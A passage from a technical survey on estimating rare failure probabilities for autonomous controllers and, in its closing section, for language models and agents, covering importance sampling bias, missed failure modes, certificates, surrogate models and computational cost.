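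A Markov chain is biased as long as it depends on its starting point. If a chain with σ = 0.2 starts at the most likely failure of the drift example, the average of its squared pushes is, by a rough calculation, about 4% too low over the first 1,000 steps and about 0.4% too low over the first 10,000. This biases estimates of μ in methods that average along the chain, and it may explain why path sampling overestimated μ in the NASA experiment. It does not bias the estimate if the chain only supplies a proposal for fresh runs.

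Decisions that depend on earlier results can also bias an estimate. Suppose an engineer uses plain Monte Carlo until the first failure, which happens in run J, and reports 1/J. The average of this estimate is

E[1/J] = −μ · ln μ / (1 − μ),

which is 10.4 times the true probability in the drift example. Stopping at the tenth failure and reporting 10/J reduces the overestimate to about 11%, and reporting 9/(J − 1) removes it completely. The adaptive thresholds of subset simulation cause a similar, usually small bias.

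Logarithms and ratios introduce bias because they are not linear. If an unbiased estimate has a small relative error r, its logarithm is too low by about r²/2 on average, and its reciprocal is too high by a fraction of about r². At r = 10%, these biases are only 0.5% and 1%, but they matter more for less precise estimates. Path sampling estimates log μ, with a standard error of 0.575 in the NASA experiment. Even if that estimate were unbiased and normally distributed, converting it back to a probability would make it 18% too high on average.

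Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N also makes the estimate a ratio, which biases it. Vehtari and colleagues note that this bias is of order 1/N, but N may have to be very large before the bias becomes small. In the one-sided drift example with a mean push of 0.8, the weights of all runs, safe ones included, should average 1. In a typical batch of 10,000 runs the average is closer to 0.5, so dividing by it would roughly double the estimate of μ.

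An unbiased estimator can still be far too low almost every time if very rare batches give enormous overestimates that balance the rest. Reported error bars are least reliable in this case.

### Missing half of the failures

Suppose the vehicle fails when it drifts by at least 20 in either direction, so μ is 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. The engineer knows only about failures on the right and draws 10,000 runs with a mean push of 0.8. About 5,000 of them fail, and the estimate is about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ with a reported relative error of 2.1%. The usual 95% interval, from 3.04 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.30 × 10⁻⁵, excludes the true value, which is 47 standard errors above the estimate.

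A run from this proposal fails on the left only if it ends at least eight standard deviations below its mean drift, which has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The chance that a batch contains such a run is about 6 in a trillion. In such a batch, the run would have an average weight of 5 × 10¹⁰, and the estimate would be about five million, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Multiplying this estimate by its chance of occurring gives 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, exactly the missing half of μ. The estimator is therefore unbiased, but its true relative error is about 33 million percent.

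Drawing more runs from the same proposal makes the problem harder to notice. With a million runs, the reported error falls to 0.2% while the estimate stays at half the true value. It would take about 10¹⁵ runs to have an even chance of seeing a single failure on the left. Repeating the experiment with other random seeds wouldn't reveal the problem either, because all the estimates would agree on the same wrong value.

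| 10,000 runs | One-sided failure, mean push +0.8 | Two-sided failure, mean push +0.8 | Two-sided failure, half of the runs at +0.8 and half at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True μ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.33 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Typical estimate | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.33 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Reported relative error | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Failing runs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Effective sample size of the failing runs | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

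With the same random seed, the simulations in the first two columns produce identical output except in about 6 batches per trillion. No statistic computed from that output can show which of the two problems the engineer has.

Choosing a proposal by its estimated variance can make matters worse. In the two-sided problem, the proposal that covers only the right side has a quarter of the estimated variance of the one that covers both sides, because its estimate is half as large. A program that searches for the lowest estimated variance would therefore select the wrong proposal.

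Arief and colleagues report a similar underestimate in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020). The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution gave an estimate about 50% too low, with a small reported error. A longer paper on the same method, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems*, warns that black-box problems can cause dangerous underestimation that diagnostics do not detect.

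Knowing the true variance would not be enough to judge whether an estimate is reliable. If the vehicle failed at a drift of 20 to the right or 40 to the left, failures on the left would have a total probability of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Ignoring them would be harmless, and practically every batch of 10,000 runs would give an estimate within a few percent of μ. But the weights of the failures on the left are so large that the estimator's true relative error would still be about 530,000%.

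### What the weights can reveal

Weight diagnostics can reveal a failure mode that the proposal rarely reaches, if at least one run has reached it. Suppose the engineer of the two-sided problem uses a mean push of 0.2 and draws a batch of a million runs. About one such batch in four contains a failure on the left, with a weight of about 110, compared with about 0.02 for a typical failure on the right. That single failure raises the estimate from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ and reduces the effective sample size of the failing runs from about 1,300 to below 2. The other three batches in four look normal and have a reported relative error of 2.8%.

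The *Pareto k* statistic of Vehtari and colleagues is designed to detect heavy-tailed weights, which often come from a proposal that is too narrow. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. For N runs, the fit uses the smaller of N/5 and 3√N weights, which is 300 for 10,000 runs. The fitted shape parameter k̂ estimates how heavy the tail is. If the true value k is positive, the mean of wᵐ, where w is a weight, is finite for m below 1/k and infinite for m above it, so the variance of the weights is finite when k is below 0.5.

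Vehtari and colleagues found experimentally that estimates were still useful when k̂ was as high as about 0.7. Above that, convergence was impractically slow and the error estimates were unreliable. They illustrate the problem with two exponential distributions whose rates differ by a factor of three, a case few people would consider extreme. The weights have infinite variance, with k = 2/3, and the running averages still made large jumps after 100,000 draws.

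*Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) uses k̂ to judge whether a fitted distribution is close enough to its target. If k̂ is above 0.7, the paper recommends improving the fit or switching to Markov chain Monte Carlo. k̂ is computed only from draws from the fitted distribution, so it does not account for regions that those draws did not reach.

For a failure probability, k̂ also depends on which weights are fitted. In the drift example with a mean push of 0.8, fitting the weights of all 10,000 runs gives a k̂ well above 1, because a few safe runs with little drift have very large weights. This would be a false alarm in the one-sided problem, where the estimate of μ is accurate. Vehtari and colleagues also suggest a version of k̂ specific to the quantity h being averaged. If h can be zero, they multiply each weight by √(1 + h²). For a failure indicator, this factor is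 1 for safe runs and 1.41 for failures, so the safe runs still dominate the fit.

If the engineer uses only the failing runs, no observed weight can exceed e⁻⁸, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, the weight of a run that drifts by exactly 20 to the right. The fit gives a k̂ near −1, and Yao and colleagues interpret a negative k̂ as a sign that the weights are bounded. The fit gives the same k̂ whether the estimate is right, as in the one-sided problem, or wrong, as in the two-sided problem.

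Even the exact Pareto k would not help, because it indicates whether the variance is finite, and here the variance is finite but extremely large. The weights of the failures on the left are unbounded, but all their moments are finite, so k is zero.

Yao and colleagues also propose a test that does not use weights. They generate many artificial data sets from known parameter values, apply the approximation to each, and check whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low. The NASA experiment tested path sampling similarly, by running it 1,000 times on a problem with a known answer. Yao and colleagues warn that a method can pass on average and still fail on a particular data set. The test is useful to an engineer only if the artificial systems contain the kind of hidden failure mode that the real controller may have.

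### Deep-PrAE and the learned failure set

Deep-PrAE, short for Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, gives up a direct estimate of μ in exchange for protection against underestimates. Arief and colleagues define a *relaxed efficiency certificate*, which requires that

P(μ̂ < (1 − ε)μ) ≤ δ

for chosen small values of ε and δ, using a number of samples that grows only polynomially in log(1/μ). The estimate may be far too high. To achieve this, the method learns a region that contains all failures and estimates the probability of that larger region.

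Its importance sampling proposal is based on *dominating points*. If the disturbances x are independent standard normal variables, a set of points is dominating when every failing x satisfies a · (x − a) ≥ 0 for at least one point a in the set. Geometrically, x lies on or beyond the flat surface through a that is perpendicular to the line from the origin to a. If the proposal is a normal distribution centred at a, the weight of such an x is

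w(x) = exp(−a · (x − a) − |a|²/2) ≤ exp(−|a|²/2).

With m dominating points whose normal distributions have equal shares, the bound is computed from the point closest to the origin and grows by a factor of at most m. It holds for every failure in the region, including those that no run has reached. In the one-sided drift example, the dominating point is the trajectory with 25 pushes of 0.8, and the bound is again e⁻⁸. The two-sided problem also needs the mirrored trajectory as a second dominating point.

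To find these points for a black box and estimate the bound, the method takes five steps:

1. Simulate a set of widely spread disturbances and label each run safe or failing.
2. Assume that increasing any disturbance can never turn a failure into a safe run. Every safe run then proves that all runs with equal or smaller disturbances are safe too.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe from failing runs. Lower its cut-off for predicting failure until every run it classifies as safe belongs to the proven safe region.
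4. Use an optimisation program to find the dominating points of the region that the network classifies as failing.
5. Draw new samples around these points and use importance weights to estimate the total probability of that region.

Step 5 evaluates only the neural network, so it needs no more simulations. Since the learned region contains all real failures, its probability is an upper bound on μ. The estimate of that probability still has random error, so the certificate allows a small chance δ of an underestimate.

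The guarantee depends on the assumption in step 2, called *orthogonal monotonicity*. Arief and colleagues test their method on a driving algorithm in a car-following problem with 15 random inputs. The assumption is plausible in car-following if each disturbance measures how hard the car in front brakes, but a neural network might react badly to moderate braking and well to hard braking. The NASA drone with the sign error fails along narrow diagonal corridors, so a larger offset in one direction can make it safe again.

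The assumption is also false in the two-sided drift problem. A run with no pushes is safe, so according to step 2, every run with only negative or zero pushes would be safe. That would wrongly rule out the most likely failure on the left, where all pushes equal −0.8. An engineer could treat the two sides as separate monotone problems, but only after learning that failures can occur on both sides.

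Even when the assumption holds, the bound can be very conservative. In the one-sided drift problem, the most informative safe run has all 25 pushes just below 0.8. It proves safety only for runs with no larger push, which make up 0.26% of ordinary operation. On average, 10,000 nominal runs would certify at most 0.03% of ordinary operation as safe, leaving an upper bound on μ of about 99.97%. If the engineer described each trajectory only by its total drift, one safe run with a drift of 19.9 would give an upper bound of 3.45 × 10⁻⁵, 9% above the true value. The bound therefore depends heavily on the choice of inputs, and for a learned controller the engineer may not know such a simple description.

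### A certificate for a finite number of runs

Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper bound that does not require failures to have any particular shape. It uses a defensive mixture with a nominal share λ and a learned *surrogate* distribution q₀. Their derivation has four steps:

1. Build q₀ from separate trial runs and fix λ before the final test. Dietrich and colleagues train a Gaussian process to predict failures, enclose the predicted failure region in a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and sample uniformly inside it.
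2. Draw N independent runs from λp + (1 − λ)q₀. Let Z be the importance weight for a failing run and zero for a safe one, so that Z lies between 0 and 1/λ and has mean μ.
3. Compute the average Z̄ and the sample variance V̂.
4. Multiply each Z by λ so that it lies between 0 and 1, apply the *empirical Bernstein inequality*, and undo the scaling. The inequality bounds the mean of independent values in a known range, using their observed variance.

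With probability at least 1 − β, the result is

μ ≤ Z̄ + √(2V̂ · ln(2/β)/N) + 7 · ln(2/β)/(3λ(N − 1)).

The middle term resembles an ordinary error bar. The last term allows for large weights that may not have appeared in the sample. The bound holds for any finite N, whereas the usual error bar relies on a normal approximation.

In the hard case, suppose λ is 0.1, β is 0.05, and q₀ covers only failures on the right. With 10,000 runs, Z̄ is typically 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the middle term is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the last term is 8.6 × 10⁻³. The bound is true but about 136 times as large as μ.

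The bound remains valid when the surrogate misses a region because about λN runs still come from the nominal distribution, and the guarantee for that region depends only on those runs. If none of them reaches the region, the 3/N bound applied to λN runs limits its probability to about 3/(λN), or 0.003 in the hard case. The certificate's last term, 8.6/(λN), is large enough to cover this. Without nominal runs, λ would be zero and the bound infinite.

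This also limits how small a failure probability the method can certify. At 95% confidence, the bound cannot fall below about 8.6/(λN), even with a perfect surrogate. Plain Monte Carlo gives a bound of 3/N when no run fails. For the one-sided drift example with λ = 0.1, reducing the last term alone to 10% of μ would take about 27 million runs, while plain Monte Carlo needs 3.16 million for a relative error of 10%. The certificate can improve on plain simulation when there are enough failures that random variation is the main source of uncertainty, but not when the aim is to show that failures are extremely rare.

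Dietrich and colleagues tested the certificate on two systems with fairly common failures. In the first, a car must brake behind another. They computed a set of supposedly safe starting conditions assuming the car can brake at 8 m/s², then simulated the car braking at only 3 m/s². The failure probability was 0.00845. The certificate approached this value at a rate close to 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for a standard bound from plain simulation. They explain that the faster rate occurs when the proposal matches the failure region and the variance approaches zero. But the nominal share λ keeps the variance above zero. Even with a perfect surrogate, the relative variance per run is about λ/(1 − λ) for a rare failure, so the rate must eventually return to 1/√N.

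In the second test, a hand-written controller keeps a simulated quadrotor between 0.92 and 1.5 metres, with one second at the start to reach the lower limit. The surrogate missed some failures. With a million runs, λ = 0.85 and β = 10⁻⁶, the certificate gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain simulation. The true probability was about 0.0137, based on 100 million plain runs.

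The size of that improvement is uncertain. According to the formula, even a perfect surrogate should typically give a bound of about 0.0139 with these settings, and a surrogate that missed a tenth of the failures should give about 0.0140. Rounding and chance could explain a small part of the difference. The last term contributes only 4 × 10⁻⁵ here, because plain simulation would produce about 13,700 failures in a million runs.

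The stated confidence applies to a single bound with settings fixed in advance. If an engineer tries ten values of λ and reports the smallest bound, the chance of an error can be up to ten times as large. Using β/10 for each attempt restores the guarantee. At β = 10⁻⁶ this change has little effect, since ln(2/β) only increases from 14.5 to 16.8.

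## Sample efficiency: what an estimate costs

A method's efficiency is the error it achieves for a given total cost. Suppose that preparation costs S, each run of the final estimate costs c, and V is the relative variance per run. A relative error of r then takes

total cost = S + c · V/r².

Most of the theory concerns V and how it grows as failures become rarer. In practice, S and c can matter more.

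### Efficiency as failures become rarer

A method has *bounded relative error* if V stays below a fixed limit however small μ becomes. The same number of runs is then enough for any failure probability. *Logarithmic efficiency* is a weaker condition. If Z is the contribution of one run (its weight if it fails, otherwise zero), the condition is

log E_q[Z²] / log μ → 2 as μ → 0.

Let μ be the failure probability and Z the estimate of it from one run sampled under q. The ratio log E_q[Z²] / log μ cannot exceed 2, because E_q[Z²] is at least μ². For plain Monte Carlo the ratio is 1. If it tends to 2 as μ tends to 0, the number of runs needed for a fixed relative error grows more slowly than any power of 1/μ.

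In the drift example, a proposal whose mean drift equals the threshold is logarithmically efficient but does not have bounded relative error. V grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, so reaching a 10% error takes 450 runs at a threshold of 20 and about 690 at a threshold of 30. Plain Monte Carlo needs 3.16 million and 100 billion runs at the same thresholds.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that both criteria can be too strict. What an engineer wants is a small chance of a large error. The usual link between this chance and the variance is Chebyshev's inequality,

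P(|μ̂ − μ| > δμ) ≤ V/(Nδ²),

which guarantees a good estimate when V is small but does not show that a large V makes the estimate bad. With failures at a drift of 20 to the right or 40 to the left, for example, a one-sided proposal is accurate despite its enormous V.

Bai and colleagues propose an alternative, *probabilistic efficiency*, which is defined by the error itself. The number of runs may grow as μ shrinks, but more slowly than any power of 1/μ. Under that limit, a method is strongly efficient if, with any chosen level of confidence, its relative error tends to zero, and weakly efficient if the error stays below 100%. They prove that, under standard conditions on the tails of the distribution, a proposal needs to cover only the most likely dominating points to be strongly efficient.

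Using only some of the dominating points can save a great deal of searching. One experiment added random noise to all 784 pixels of an image given to a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week of computing, and there may be many more. Estimates based on one point were practically the same as those based on 41, but the error bars were less reliable. At the highest noise level, nominal 95% intervals contained the reference value in 88% of repetitions with one point and 95% with 100.

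Weak efficiency is so lenient a standard that a method that always returns a hundredth of the true probability would meet it. In a two-sided random walk, a one-sided proposal gave about half the true probability, with fairly narrow error bars. Bai and colleagues consider such an underestimate acceptable when only the order of magnitude matters. They also warn that probabilistic efficiency should complement the older criteria and that better diagnostics for underestimation are still needed. For a neural-network controller, the harder problem is knowing that the omitted failure modes are less likely than the included ones.

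### Counting every run

The full cost includes several items that a comparison can easily omit:

| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding a first failure | 100,000 runs for NASA's five-step aircraft problem |
| Training the proposal | 4,000 chain steps before 2,400 weighted runs in the drift example |
| Burn-in | On the order of 100 steps per chain in the drift example |
| Rejected moves | Up to 58% of simulations in the drift example with σ = 0.2 |
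| Gradients | Two to three times the computing time per run in Dawson and Fan's experiments |
| Tuning | All trial runs with other step sizes, thresholds or network designs |

Leaving out training runs can reverse a ranking. In the drift example, a chain of 100,000 steps takes about 16 times as many runs in total as one of 4,000, but it looks five times better if only the fresh runs are counted. Delecki and colleagues avoided this problem by including training runs in SPAIS's budget of 50,000.

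If all runs cost the same, plain Monte Carlo is cheaper whenever

1/μ < S · r² + V.

With a search of 100,000 runs and a target error of 10%, this holds for failure probabilities above about 10⁻³. If an error of 30% is acceptable, it holds above about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The calculation changes if an engineer uses the same search for several estimates, for example to compare slightly different versions of a controller.

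The total computation for an estimate also includes work done outside the simulator, such as searching for dominating points. At the highest noise level, the digit classifier had an error probability of 1.17 × 10⁻⁵, so ten million plain Monte Carlo runs give a relative error of about 9%. Bai and colleagues ran ten billion to obtain their reference values. For a network with two layers of 20 neurons, that many runs may well take less computation than a week of searching for dominating points. With a slow driving simulator, even ten million runs would be impractical.

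### The exponential of the divergence

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, make the rule of roughly exp(D) runs more precise, where D is the divergence D(q*‖q). In the following bounds, both probabilities on the right refer to trajectories drawn from q*. If N = exp(D + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

E|μ̂/μ − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P(log(q*/q) > D + t/2).

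If instead N = exp(D − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1

P(μ̂ ≥ (1 − δ)μ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P(log(q*/q) ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ).

The second bound explains why too few runs usually give an underestimate. Each run from the proposal has a probability of at most exp(−D + t/2) of producing a failure for which q*/q is greater than exp(D − t/2), so the chance that any of the N runs produces one is at most e^(−t/2). If most of μ comes from these failures, a typical batch contains none of them, and its estimate leaves out most of μ.

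The number of failures in a batch is therefore not a reliable sign that the estimate has converged. Beh and colleagues show that the expected number of failing runs can grow without limit while the estimate does not converge, because those runs are not the failures that matter most.

Over T time steps, the importance weight is a product, so D is a sum with one term per step. If the average mismatch per step is d, the required number of runs grows roughly as exp(dT). With 10,000 runs, D can be at most about 9.2. If the proposal differs from the target only in the means of standard normal disturbances, the typical error per disturbance can be 0.86 with 25 disturbances, but only 0.12 with 1,200. A proposal for a long simulation must therefore be much more accurate at each step than one for a short simulation.

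Chatterjee and Diaconis also argue that a sample size based on the variance is often larger than necessary. For binomial distributions, they find that the exponents of both sample sizes grow in proportion to the number of trials, but the one based on the variance is larger. The difference matters less at moderate values of D. Shifting 200 irrelevant disturbances by 0.3 each multiplies the second moment by exp(18) but adds only 9 to D, which corresponds to about 8,100 times as many runs. However, the logarithm of q*/q varies from one failure to another, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. Allowing for two standard deviations raises the factor to exp(17.5), almost as large as the one based on the variance.

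An error in the direction of the shift multiplies the number of runs needed by a larger factor as failures become rarer. In the drift example, the most efficient direction has all pushes equal. According to a formula by Beh and colleagues, a proposal whose mean points 30 degrees away from this direction has an additional divergence of about 2.2, even if the shift has the best length for its direction. This additional divergence multiplies the number of runs by about 9. With a threshold of 30, the factor is about 110.

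An engineer can also reduce the divergence of each step by going through intermediate distributions, as *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests. In the drift example, a single step from the nominal to the failure distribution has D = 10.4 and takes on the order of 31,600 runs. Five steps, each with a fifth of that divergence, take on the order of 5 × 8 = 40 runs in total. Actual totals are much higher because every step needs enough runs for an accurate estimate, but the smaller divergence per step is why subset simulation and bridge sampling scale well.

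### Low-rank mixture proposals

With hundreds of disturbances, the main difficulty is often fitting the proposal's covariance matrix, which has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries for d inputs. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, use mixtures of normal distributions whose covariance matrices have the form

C = s²I + WWᵀ,

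where I is the identity matrix, s² a common variance and W a table with d rows and a small number ℓ of columns. Each component of the mixture can then have its own variance in ℓ directions and the variance s² in all others. For d = 202 and ℓ = 8, this reduces the number of values to fit from 20,503 to 1,617 per component. The density still has a simple formula, so the importance weights are easy to compute.

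Kruse and colleagues tested eight-component mixtures with the cross-entropy method in 50 trials per system, using batches of 10,000 runs. The table gives the average error and, after the ± sign, the spread between trials. The last column gives the relative error of plain Monte Carlo with as many runs as the low-rank method.

| System (inputs) | μ | Low-rank error | Low-rank runs | Full-rank error | Plain Monte Carlo |
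|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four flat boundaries (40) | 9.55 × 10⁻⁴ | −2.4% ± 1.8% | 30,000 | −99.7% | 19% |
| Four flat boundaries (60) | 9.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1% ± 2.7% | 30,000 | −99.9% | 19% |
| Oscillator (100) | 9.55 × 10⁻⁴ | −1.2% ± 2.4% | 30,000 | −99.9% | 19% |
| Oscillator (200) | 9.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4% ± 3.1% | 30,000 | −99.9% | 19% |
| F-16 ground avoidance (202) | 6.11 × 10⁻⁴ | −49% ± 62% | 69,000 | −99.9% | 15% |

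Most of the 2.4% error in the first result comes from the reference value. The exact failure probability for the problem with four boundaries is 9.30 × 10⁻⁴, regardless of the number of inputs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 3.3 million runs to reach a spread of 1.8%, so the low-rank method is about 110 times as efficient if all three batches are counted, or 330 times if only the last one is.

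On the F-16, plain Monte Carlo is clearly more efficient than the low-rank method. If the reported spread is a standard deviation, about 2,600 plain runs would match the overall error that the low-rank method reached with 69,000 runs. Still, the low-rank proposals produced both stalls and crashes into the ground, whereas the full-rank proposals produced only stalls. A version that moves its samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo took 158,800 runs with low-rank mixtures and underestimated μ by 64% on average. SPAIS handled an F-16 problem with 1,200 inputs and a failure probability about nine times lower than in this one, possibly because its proposal responds to the aircraft's state.

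### Surrogate models

When a simulation takes minutes or hours, even a few thousand runs may be too many. A surrogate model can then replace most of them. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a Gaussian process to predict each input's probability of failure. The simulator only has to report whether a run failed. Each round adds three runs:

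1. *Exploration* picks the input with the greatest uncertainty, giving preference to inputs that are likely in ordinary operation.
2. *Boundary refinement* picks an input where the predicted probability is close to 0.5, with a bonus for uncertainty and the same preference for likely inputs.
3. *Failure sampling* draws an input from the nominal distribution restricted to the predicted failure region.

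The preference for likely inputs in the first two steps fades over time, so later rounds also examine unlikely ones. After the last round, the method evaluates the surrogate on a grid of 500 × 500 points and adds up the nominal probability of the points that the surrogate classifies as failures.

Moss and colleagues tried the method on three artificial problems with two inputs each. With 999 runs, the errors were 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%. Four schemes that place runs without using earlier results had errors of 26% to 58%, 17% to 27% and 0.3% to 10% with the same number of runs. On the second problem, which has two separate failure regions, they also tested each step alone with only 90 runs. Boundary refinement alone had an error of 94%, because it concentrated on failures already found. Exploration alone had an error of 4.4%, not much worse than the 3.6% for all three steps together, but only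 4% of its runs failed, compared with 30% for the three together.

They then used a flight simulator to test a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. The two inputs were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a run failed if the network did not detect the runway. Of 999 runs, 571 failed, and the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³. The same number of plain Monte Carlo runs would have produced about six failures, for a relative error of 41%. The true value is unknown, but about 17,000 plain runs would be enough to check the estimate to within 10%. Xwing was using the method to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

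The estimate comes entirely from the surrogate, so classification errors bias it:

surrogate's probability − μ = P(false alarms) − P(missed failures).

Evaluating the surrogate at more points does not reduce this bias, and a surrogate with high overall accuracy can still have a large one. On the first artificial problem, a surrogate built from evenly spread runs classified 99.2% of the input space correctly, yet its estimate was off by 45%. With μ near 10⁻⁵, missing a failure region with a nominal probability of 10⁻⁵ would reduce the estimate to almost zero.

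The remedy is to use the surrogate only for designing the proposal and compute the final estimate with the real simulator. Gao and Karniadakis (2026) do this in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*. They train a neural-network surrogate on real simulations near the predicted failure boundary, choosing inputs that differ from earlier ones, and use it to update the proposal. They draw the next training inputs from the new proposal, so the surrogate needs to be accurate only where the proposal puts its samples. On test problems with up to 100 inputs, their method was about as accurate as adaptive importance sampling without a surrogate and needed far fewer real simulations.

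If the final runs are new and their weights use the real outcomes, surrogate errors increase the variance but do not bias the estimate. An engineer can also keep the surrogate's prediction ĝ, which is 1 for a predicted failure and 0 otherwise, and use real runs only to correct it:

μ = E_p[ĝ] + E_q[w · (1{f ≥ γ} − ĝ)].

The first term needs no simulations. Only runs that the surrogate misclassifies contribute to the second. As in ordinary importance sampling, the correction works only if sampling from q produces the failures that the surrogate missed.

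Bayesian Safety Validation works best with a handful of inputs. A grid with 500 values for each of the 25 pushes in the drift example would have about 3 × 10⁶⁷ points. The time to fit the Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of runs.

### Parallel computing

How long an engineer has to wait depends on how many runs can be done in parallel, as well as on the total number of runs. Independent runs can be spread across all available machines, but the steps of a Markov chain must be run in order because each starts from the result of the previous one. The table gives rough waiting times for a 10% error in the drift example, assuming 1,000 machines and one-minute runs. These times exclude the search for a first failure, which only the two methods with random-walk chains need.

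| Method | Total runs | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 3.16 million | 2.2 days |
| One chain of 4,000 steps, then importance sampling | 6,400 | 2.8 days |
| 100 chains of 140 steps, then importance sampling | 16,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Subset simulation with ρ = 0.1 | 39,000 | 45 minutes |
| Cross-entropy method in batches of 1,000 | 3,600 | 4 minutes |

Plain Monte Carlo finishes before the single chain, although it uses about 500 times as much computing. Splitting the chain into 100 shorter ones more than doubles the number of runs, because each chain needs its own burn-in, but cuts the wait from days to hours. Subset simulation works well in parallel because each level consists of hundreds of short chains. Bayesian Safety Validation, as published, would gain little from a large cluster because it chooses its 999 runs in 333 rounds of three.

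## Rare failures of language models and agents

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program normally draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. An agent works the same way, but some of its output is tool calls, such as commands to run code or delete a file. The results of these calls are added to the text the model uses to compute its next token. The whole run is a trajectory, and each random draw is a disturbance.

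The nominal probability of a response y = (y₁, …, y_L) to an input x is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

The model computes the probability of each token it generates, so the engineer doesn't have to assume these probabilities, as is usually necessary. If a changed copy of the model serves as the proposal q, the importance weight is the product of the ratios p/q over the tokens. The results of tool calls follow the same distribution under p and q, so their factors cancel.

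GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it has about 10⁴⁷ possible responses of just ten tokens. Small mismatches in the importance weights also compound, as in any long simulation. A mismatch that increases the second moment of the weights by 0.1% per token increases it by a factor of about 22,000 over a long agent run of 10,000 tokens.

### Random inputs and random outputs

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because the model seldom responds to a given input in that way. The failure probability in operation averages over both:

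μ = E_x[P(failure | x)].

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a model fails on random inputs. The model always outputs its most likely token, so the input alone determines whether it fails. Most later methods fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random sampling leads to failure, so an estimate for one prompt does not measure the risk from others.

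Many of the methods for controllers need a graded failure score, which is often unavailable for language models. It is easy to define whether an agent deleted important data, but most harmless runs provide no measure of how close the agent came to doing so. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* considers training a second model to supply the score. That model would need examples of failure to learn from, and on average only one in every 1/μ ordinary runs fails.

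### Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling

For Wu and Hilton, a failure is the event that the model's top choice after a random input is one particular token. This does provide a score, the *logit* M(x), the number that the model assigns to the target token before converting all such numbers into probabilities. Their method samples inputs from a tilted distribution,

q(x) = p(x) · exp(M(x)/T) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(M(x)/T)],

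where a lower temperature T favours high logits more strongly. A Markov chain draws from q as follows:

1. Start from a random input and choose one of its token positions at random.
2. Compute the gradient of M at that position. It gives a linear estimate of how much each possible replacement token would raise the logit.
3. Draw a replacement with probability proportional to its nominal probability times exp(gradient/T).
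4. Run the model on the new input and accept or reject it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.
5. Repeat, discard the burn-in, and weight the remaining inputs.

The importance weight is p/q = Z · exp(−M/T), so the estimate from n recorded inputs is

μ̂ = Z · (1/n) · Σ exp(−M(xⱼ)/T) · 1{xⱼ fails}.

To find Z from the same inputs, Wu and Hilton average exp(−M/T) over q. The exponentials cancel and leave

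E_q[exp(−M/T)] = Σₓ [p(x) · exp(M(x)/T)/Z] · exp(−M(x)/T) = 1/Z.

The estimate of Z is therefore one over the average of exp(−M/T), which is the harmonic mean of exp(M/T). Substituting it gives

μ̂ = Σ exp(−M(xⱼ)/T) · 1{xⱼ fails} / Σ exp(−M(xⱼ)/T).

The last line of the published pseudocode instead uses exp(M/T)/Z, which is q/p, the inverse of the correct weight. If half of the recorded inputs failed and μ were 10⁻⁶, that line would return at least 250,000 on average. The error is probably a misprint, because the formula in the paper's text is correct.

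The harmonic mean causes the same trouble here as in Bayesian statistics, because it depends on ordinary inputs with low logits, which are rare under q. The formula also divides by the sum of the weights, which roughly doubled the estimate in the drift example. Wu and Hilton report that the method of estimating Z made little difference in their experiments, where other errors were larger.

The experiments used transformers (the standard language-model architecture) with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random inputs, including English words and fragments of Python code. The targets were up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget of about 65,536 model calls, too few for plain Monte Carlo to produce a failure in most cases. The Markov chain method used another 32,768 calls for burn-in before these, and it also needed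 gradients.

The reference probabilities come from 4.3 billion plain samples. A failure with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to occur about four times in that many samples, so the smallest reference probabilities are uncertain by about 50%.

The table converts the reported squared errors of log μ̂ into a typical factor by which the estimates were wrong. The baseline is the best constant guess for each input distribution. The methods in the next two rows extrapolate from the model's internal numbers. "Independent tokens" is a simpler form of importance sampling in which q samples each position independently.

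| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal fit to logits | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Activation extrapolation | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
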